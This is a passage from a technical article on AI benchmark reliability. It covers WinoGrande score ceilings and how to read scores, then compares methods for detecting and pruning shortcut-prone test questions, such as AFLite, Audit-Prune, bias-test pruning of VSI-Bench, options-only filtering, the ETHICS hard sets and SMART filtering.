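Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original challenge's organizers, wrote that UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". They accept that language models are very good at working out what a pronoun refers to, but say they were wrong to assume this requires common sense. People solve the trophy sentence by thinking about sizes and containers, but a machine may use another method. A model that appears to use the fact that small things fit into large ones when it resolves a pronoun may also be unable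 to use that fact when it plans how to pack a box.

In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Others suggested requiring programs to explain their answers, but the organizers decided against it because they had no clear way to grade explanations. They now doubt that any large set of short questions of one type can test common sense adequately, and would prefer tasks such as answering open questions about a long document or following spoken or written instructions for a new job.

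Much of their case rests on the failures of systems from 2022 and earlier, such as GPT-3's mistakes and models that could choose the right answer but not the right explanation for it. We can't assume that the models of 2026 still fail in these ways. The argument about coverage holds up better, because a test made up mostly of short physical and social puzzles leaves out much of what people know, however well a model does on it.

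The case for real skill has become stronger since then. UNICORN could learn WinoGrande's quirks from tens of thousands of training questions, whereas a base model that sees five examples has little chance to learn them from the prompt. If that model hasn't trained on the benchmark, a score of 85% is better evidence of general ability than UNICORN's 91% was. Kocijan and colleagues themselves point out that the criticisms in *Back to Square One* apply to fine-tuned systems. Ordinary word associations, such as the one between anxiety and bad nerves, could still explain some answers, because a model can learn them without WinoGrande's training set.

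### How high can a score go?

No published audit appears to have counted the wrong answers in WinoGrande's answer key. Gevers and colleagues came closest when they checked the quality of the development set before rewording it. They removed 82 of its 1,267 questions as flawed and left another 22 out of their experiments because one annotator had doubts. These 104 questions make up 8.2% of the set.

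A flawed question can still have a correct answer. Some of the 82 had grammatical errors, and others were too easy to solve by word association, which would raise scores if anything. A perfect solver would score 93.5% if the key had the wrong answer for all 82, about 97% if the key was right but the 82 questions were so unclear that the solver had to guess, and 100% if every question was answerable and correctly keyed.

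The human score of 94.0% is only a rough guide to the real ceiling, which is probably somewhat higher. The 6% of test questions on which people disagreed with the answer key include their own mistakes as well as errors in the key. A score of 99% on the public development set would be suspicious, because the model would have to agree with the key on nearly all of the unclear questions too.

### Reading a score

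A high few-shot score, around 85%, is evidence that a model can resolve most short sentences of this kind. It doesn't show that the model would do equally well with other wording or another scoring method, and it is weak evidence of common sense in general. Among leading models, WinoGrande scores may not track general ability. Among five large base models NVIDIA compared, its own Nemotron 3 Ultra scored highest on MMLU's exam questions but lowest on WinoGrande, at 79.3%, while GLM-4.5 scored lowest on MMLU and highest on WinoGrande.

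A low score is informative mainly for small models. *HobbyLM* (2026), which describes models built on a hobbyist's budget, reports 52.4% with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, 49.7% to 55.2%, includes the 50% expected by chance, so the model may be guessing. For a model that does well on other benchmarks, a low score is a reason to check the setup first, because the choice of scoring method changed T5's score by ten points.

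Small gaps between models mean very little. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of the 1,267 development questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points, so a gap of less than about 2 points isn't reliable evidence that one model is better. *DeepSeek-V4* treats scores as equal only if they differ by no more than 0.3 points, which is fewer than four questions. By that rule, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 79.5%, counts as better than the older DeepSeek-V3.2, at 78.9%, but the difference is about eight questions and could easily be chance.

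Scores can differ more between reports than between models. DeepSeek's 78.9% is a zero-shot score, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports 83.4% with five examples for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a closely related and possibly identical base model. That 4.5-point gap is more than twice the 2-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

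## What other ways are there to find and remove shortcut examples?

AFLite's classifiers use an embedding of the whole example, so the method can't distinguish answers that are predictable from a shortcut from those that are predictable because the network has learned the skill. Other methods give the detector less information. For example, if a classifier never receives the question, its correct answers can't come from understanding it. Restricting the input generally makes a detector less likely to flag skill as an artifact, but it also causes the detector to miss more artifacts.

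### Six features of an answer

Audit-Prune, the filter that Namjoo and colleagues built for TruthfulQA's 790 two-option questions, reduces each answer to six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges (words like "probably"), how many words it has, their average length, and the share of them that are distinct. A logistic regression on these numbers classifies 68.9% of the answers correctly without using the questions. Most of the signal comes from negation. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

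Audit-Prune then looks for the questions that contribute most to this imbalance. For each question and each feature *f*, it takes the true answer's value minus the false answer's value and divides by the feature's standard deviation, which gives a gap Δ*z*. It ignores any feature on which the question's gap runs against the average gap in the dataset. The question's score is

*b* = Σ |β| · |Δ*z*|, summed over the remaining features,

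where β is the weight that the logistic regression gives to the feature. Suppose true answers tend to have more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words. If a question's true answer has two standard deviations more negations than its false answer but is one standard deviation shorter, the score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The length adds nothing, because it goes against the pattern.

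The filter removes the question with the highest score, recalculates everything, and repeats this until the six features separate true answers from false ones with an AUC of at most 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. It then restores each removed question that doesn't push the AUC back above that limit. On TruthfulQA, it removed 403 questions and restored 89, which left 476. AFLite never restores questions, so one that it removes early stays out even if later removals make it harmless.

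Namjoo and colleagues compared Audit-Prune with AFLite and with random removal at four sizes. The table gives the AUC of the six features on the remaining questions. Their AUC on the full benchmark is 0.715.

| Questions kept | Audit-Prune | AFLite | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| 536 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.716 |
| 476 | 0.528 | 0.603 | 0.715 |
| 408 | 0.519 | 0.586 | 0.710 |

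All three methods kept the ranking of 14 open models close to the original. At 476 questions, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.915 for Audit-Prune, 0.951 for AFLite and 0.945 for random removal. The 95% confidence interval for Audit-Prune, 0.81 to 0.99, includes the other two values, so these differences are weak evidence that any method preserves the ranking better than the others.

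Audit-Prune was almost certain to win on AUC because it removes questions to lower that number, while AFLite never received the six features. A fairer comparison would use features that neither filter had used. Namjoo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, using embeddings from nine different models, and tested them on 131 new questions with the usual cues reversed. In these questions, the false answers are long and hedged and open with a negation, while the true ones are short, flat assertions. For five of the nine models, training on the cleaned questions gave significantly better results than training on all 790. With embeddings from Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, results did not change significantly for any of the nine.

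This is decent evidence that cleaning helps, but it doesn't show that Audit-Prune cleans better than AFLite, since nobody trained the classifiers on AFLite's selection. Even after training on the cleaned set, a classifier that uses only the six features got all 131 reversed questions wrong, which shows that some of the pattern remains.

Audit-Prune could still confuse skill with an artifact, but it is much less likely to than AFLite, because counting negations takes no knowledge of the world. The correct answer to a question about a myth is often "no" or "nothing happens", so part of the imbalance comes from the subject matter, and the losses are uneven as a result. Audit-Prune kept one of ten questions about politics and six of 22 about superstitions, but all 11 of the questions in which a model might mistake its own location. Its search is also not optimal, since at a limit of 0.55 it kept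 492 questions, while a variant with a different score kept 559.

Even without the pruning, the six features provide a quick check for any benchmark with written answers. On HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, their AUC is 0.973, mainly because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the real ones 2.3. On PIQA, whose makers filtered it with AFLite, their AUC is only 0.509. AFLite may be the reason, but Namjoo and colleagues didn't test PIQA's unfiltered questions. A low AUC also doesn't rule out cues outside the six features, and the word lists behind the features cover only English.

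### Questions about a video, without the video

For tests that combine text with images or video, the obvious part to withhold is the images or video. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies tests of visual understanding, including VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about the size, number and position of objects in videos of rooms. Its makers generated most of the questions from templates, and the answers are badly skewed. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Some questions in CV-Bench, a similar test with still images, ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

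Benchmark makers often check for such problems with a "blind" test, in which a model answers without the image. This test measures what the model can already guess, but not what it could learn to guess with training. Brown and colleagues therefore train a model on the test set itself. They divide the questions into five parts and fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a language model, on the text and answers of four of them. The model then answers the fifth part without images. After five rounds, every question has a bias score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gave to the right option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer was to the right one.

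Like AFLite, this stress test scores each example with models trained on other examples from the same pool. But the models get no visual input, so a high score can't come from visual skill. It can still come from ordinary knowledge. For example, a language model can estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. To separate knowledge from patterns in the test, Brown and colleagues subtract the score that the same model gets before it trains on any of the questions.

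| Benchmark | Before training on the test | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, shows why the subtraction matters. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the pictures, yet Qwen2-7B gained almost nothing from training on the test, so blind success on MMMU comes mostly from models' prior knowledge. An ordinary blind test can also miss shortcuts that training reveals. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training raised its MMStar score by 5.4 points and its VSI-Bench score by 13.6.

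Models aren't normally given the answers to four fifths of a test, so the score after training on them measures what a model could exploit, not what models do exploit. But a model can learn the same patterns from legitimate training data if the same templates produced it. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms, its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without seeing the video.

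Brown and colleagues repair a benchmark by running AFLite's loop with the stress test's bias scores instead of predictability scores, a method they call iterative bias pruning. For VSI-Bench, they replaced the language model with a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, which trains in seconds on features such as the average size of each kind of object. They made the released cleaned version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with separate handwritten filters for each question type rather than with this loop. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

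The table gives the scores of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. The gap is the advantage that it gets from the video.

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 54% removed by hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| 54% removed by automated pruning | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54% removed at random | – | – | 12.2 to 12.4 |

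A filter that targets guessable questions is expected to lower the blind score, so the comparison with random removal is more informative. Few studies of AFLite's effects on tests include one. This comparison shows that the wider gap depends on which questions were removed. Automated pruning widened the gap more than random removal did but less than people who had studied the data, and only when it ran within each question type. When it ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical ones together, and removed about a fifth of the benchmark, the gap stayed at 12.4.

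The hand-written filters deleted 54% of the questions and, with them, 38% of the correct answers gained from seeing the video. That gain fell from about 636 questions (12.4% of 5,130) to 394 (16.7% of 2,362). The filters also changed what the test covers, since they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but 2.3% of the easy ones. For this reason, Brown and colleagues release the filtered set as a separate test, not as a replacement. The gap between scores with and without the video widened much only for the two models that scored highest without it before filtering.

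On MMMU, where the stress test had found almost no shortcuts to learn, pruning did no better than removing questions at random. Pruning 100 questions changed one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range produced by 1,000 random removals. This is reassuring, but the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

### Options without the question

The natural counterpart for text-only tests seems to be deleting the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Does Question Really Matter?* with 17 open language models and six benchmarks. Before any pruning, Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of the six benchmarks without seeing the questions. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag from the endings alone and 89.2% with the whole item.

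For each item, they shuffle the options four times and ask a model to choose the correct one each time, without the question. If it chooses the official answer at least twice, they count the item as compromised. They do this with every model and delete the compromised items. The shuffling prevents a model from choosing the official answer twice merely because it tends to choose option A.

Two out of four is a low bar. A model that guesses at random among four options will clear it with a probability of

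1 − (3/4)⁴ − 4 · (1/4) · (3/4)³ ≈ 0.26.

Cao and colleagues' own check of the rule gives about the same figure. They trained a model on 5,000 HellaSwag items and tested whether the rule could distinguish them from 5,000 MMLU items it had not seen in training. The rule flagged 84.7% of the HellaSwag items, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 26% of the MMLU items. If one model's success is enough to delete an item, as the description suggests, then 17 models guessing independently would delete more than 99% of a flawless benchmark. Real models often make the same guesses, so they would delete fewer items, but the rule must still remove many sound questions. Cao and colleagues left one of their six benchmarks, C-Eval, out of the pruned results because too little of it remained.

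Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by more than 20 points on average after pruning. At least some of that drop is due to selection, because Cao and colleagues used the same 17 models to choose which items to delete and to measure accuracy on the items that remained. They didn't report how much accuracy would have fallen if they had deleted items at random or based on other models.

They attribute the models' success without seeing the questions mainly to contamination, meaning that the models had trained on the benchmarks. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so a preference for certain positions can't be the cause. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%, which suggests that it had relied on the original set of four options. They also contaminated a model on purpose by training LLaMA-3-8B on 15 subjects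 of CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark. Its score without questions rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% on 15 others.

The last experiment shows that contamination can produce this effect, but not that it did so in the released models. Swapping the options could also lower the accuracy of a knowledgeable model that had never seen the benchmark. Four options that belong together often reveal the question, as the work on reconstructed exam questions suggests, and options from elsewhere remove that context.

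Sometimes a model doesn't even need to guess the question. One TruthfulQA item has the options "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach". Most adults can pick the true one without seeing the question, and so can a model that knows some biology. Namjoo and colleagues point out that for pairs like this, success without the question largely reflects knowledge of the world. A filter that deletes this item removes a fair test of whether a model believes that swallowed seeds grow into watermelons. Such a filter has a milder form of the flaw in AFLite's reasoning, because withholding the question rules out reading comprehension but not the knowledge that the item is meant to test.

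Such filters also date quickly. In Ovcharov's exam questions, GPT-5.6 could still guess about half of the answers after another model had screened them.

### Filters that use the whole example

Like AFLite, the filter in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses a detector that receives the whole example. The paper introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short scenarios that test whether a model can predict common moral judgments. Each task has a normal test set and a hard one. To make the hard one, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues divided the candidate scenarios into five parts, trained two small networks on four of them, and recorded each network's loss on the fifth. Loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. It is 0.05 for a confident right answer (*p* = 0.95), 0.69 for an even guess (*p* =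 0.5) and 3.0 for a confident wrong answer (*p* = 0.05). They put the scenarios with the highest average loss in the hard test set.

AFLite also keeps questions on which its classifiers are unsure, whereas ranking by loss puts confident mistakes first. Ranking by loss therefore favors questions on which the usual cues point to the wrong answer. The scores reflect this difference. In the utilitarianism task, a model must say which of two situations is more pleasant, and in the commonsense task, whether an action is clearly wrong. Guessing gives 50% on both.

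| Model | Utilitarianism, normal | Hard | Commonsense, normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 67.9% | 42.6% | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-Base | 73.4% | 44.9% | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 79.5% | 62.9% | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 73.7% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 66.0% |

The two weakest models do worse than chance, presumably because they learned cues that work in most scenarios but fail in these. GPT-3 scores 17 points below RoBERTa on the normal commonsense test but above it on both hard tests. It may have avoided the dataset's cues because it saw only a few dozen examples, in its prompt. But the two filter networks were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the hard tests may also be unfair to models in that family, a problem Phang and colleagues found with AFLite.

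Wrong answer keys are a particular danger here, since a model that correctly answers a mislabeled scenario can be marked as confidently wrong, which ranks the scenario as hard. Hendrycks and colleagues had several people relabel every scenario and dropped those without strong agreement. They describe a further round of checks for the normal test but none for the hard test, which needed it more. Still, publishing both tests keeps the easy questions available and shows readers how much a score depends on the selection.

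*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) has the more modest aim of saving computation by removing questions that every model answers correctly, since these can't help to rank the models. A question counts as easy if seven large open models, each from a different organization, all answer it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. SMART filtering deletes 90% of the easy questions and keeps a random 10%, labeled as easy, so that the benchmark can still detect when a later model has lost a basic ability. It also deletes questions that all seven models can answer from the options alone at the same confidence threshold, and half of each cluster of near-duplicates.

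| Benchmark | Questions before | After | Easy | Answerable from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 64.4% | 3.5% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 35.0% | 4.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 27.6% | 0% |

The options-only step is far stricter than Cao and colleagues' rule because it requires all seven models to agree. It will miss many compromised questions, but the models are very unlikely to have got the flagged ones right by luck.

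The rankings of 29 models hardly changed, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.95 and 0.98. This was almost guaranteed for the seven models used for filtering, because removing questions that all of them get right takes the same number of correct answers from each. Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous chatbots, provides better evidence. Its correlation with scores on the filtered ARC was 0.845, compared with 0.783 for the full benchmark and 0.774 for a random subset of equal size. The correlation rose by only 0.012 on MMLU and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA.

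SMART filtering doesn't try to distinguish questions that models answer through artifacts from those they answer through skill, and most of what it removes seems sound. When the researchers read 100 of the easy questions it had deleted, they could answer 97 themselves or with a quick web search. A bigger worry is that it keeps nearly all mislabeled questions, because seven good models will rarely all agree with a wrong answer key. Fewer than a third of ARC's questions remain after filtering, so the share that are mislabeled could triple. The researchers also tried to detect wrong answer keys automatically, but failed.

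### Rearranging, rewriting and dropping the options

Reif and Schwartz train models on examples that follow the shortcuts and test them on the exceptions, instead of filtering the shortcuts out. This arrangement is called bias-amplified splits. They find the exceptions in three alternative ways: by picking examples that RoBERTa struggles with throughout training, examples that a partial-input model struggles with, or examples whose label is in the minority among similar ones.

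They tried all three on four datasets. Compared with training on everything, training on the amplified data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the exceptions by an average of 8, 16 and 32 points, respectively. On the ordinary tests it lost only about one to four points, so it had still learned the task in the usual sense. Accuracy also dropped from 56.5% to 2.9% on part of an existing test, the HANS pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

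The three ways of finding exceptions aren't equally trustworthy. RoBERTa trained on all of Adversarial NLI got 14.8% of the first kind of exception right, when guessing would give about 33%. This is partly because they were selected for being hard for a smaller RoBERTa. But mislabeled examples are also hard to learn, and a test made of them would mark correct answers wrong.

Bias-amplified splits don't permanently remove any examples, because the original dataset stays in use alongside them. They require a large dataset, since the exceptions made up only 13% to 21% of each test set. They are also meant for models that are trained on the dataset before being tested. Someone who gives a chatbot the questions without training it can use the exceptions as a hard test, but has no use for the bias-amplified training set.

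Rewriting examples can remove the cue itself. For several ETHICS tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues had writers produce pairs of similar scenarios with different labels. In one pair, Eric sees a man running toward the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. As with Winograd-style twin sentences, the wording that the two scenarios share can't reveal which label is correct. Cues remain in the words that differ, though, and RoBERTa's scores still fell sharply on the hard tests for these tasks.

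Reworded questions have to be checked for new errors. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write questions with reversed cues, following strict instructions. In an early batch, the model often added a negation to a false answer, which made the answer true. The researchers rewrote the instructions, then screened the results with a program, a second language model and their own reading, and kept 131 of the 240 generated pairs. Rewriting a whole benchmark to this standard would take far more work than deleting a third of it.

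Chandak and colleagues, whose small model got 83% on the revised TruthfulQA from the answer options alone, propose removing the options. In answer matching, a model receives only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model judges whether that answer agrees with a reference. This removes every giveaway in the options without having to discard sound questions. But each question has to make sense by itself and have a definite answer, which rules out questions that begin "Which of the following". The judge can also make mistakes, and it has to run at every evaluation, whereas a filter runs only once, when the benchmark is built.

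Answer matching would do little to remove shortcuts from the datasets researchers first used AFLite on. A WinoGrande sentence names both candidates, so removing the list of options would not hide them. In SNLI, the options are always the same three labels, and the shortcuts are in the hypothesis.

| Method | Input to the detector | What it detects | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
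| AFLite | Embedding of the whole example | Patterns that a linear classifier can use | Sound questions that the network finds easy | A warm-up sample and one fine-tuned network |
| Audit-Prune | Six features of each answer | Imbalances in negation, hedging, length and vocabulary | Questions whose true answer is naturally a denial | Features suited to the dataset and language |
| Stress test with pruning | Text without the image | Skewed answers and repetitive templates | Some questions that do need the image | Five training runs per round |
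| Options-only pruning | Options without the question | Memorized or guessable items | Questions that knowledge alone can settle | Four shuffled trials per item for each model |
| ETHICS hard sets | Whole example | Questions that two small networks get wrong | Little, because a normal test sits beside the hard one | Ten training runs and extra label checks |
| SMART filtering | Whole example, and options alone | Questions that seven models all get right, and near-duplicates | 90% of easy questions | Running seven large models |
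| Bias-amplified splits | Whole or partial example | Exceptions to the training data's patterns | Most of the test set, for this one use | Retraining every model under test |
| Paired rewriting | No detector | Nothing, but it cancels cues in shared wording | Little | Writing and checking by people |
| Answer matching | No detector | Nothing, but it removes cues in the options | Questions that depend on their options | A judge model for every answer |
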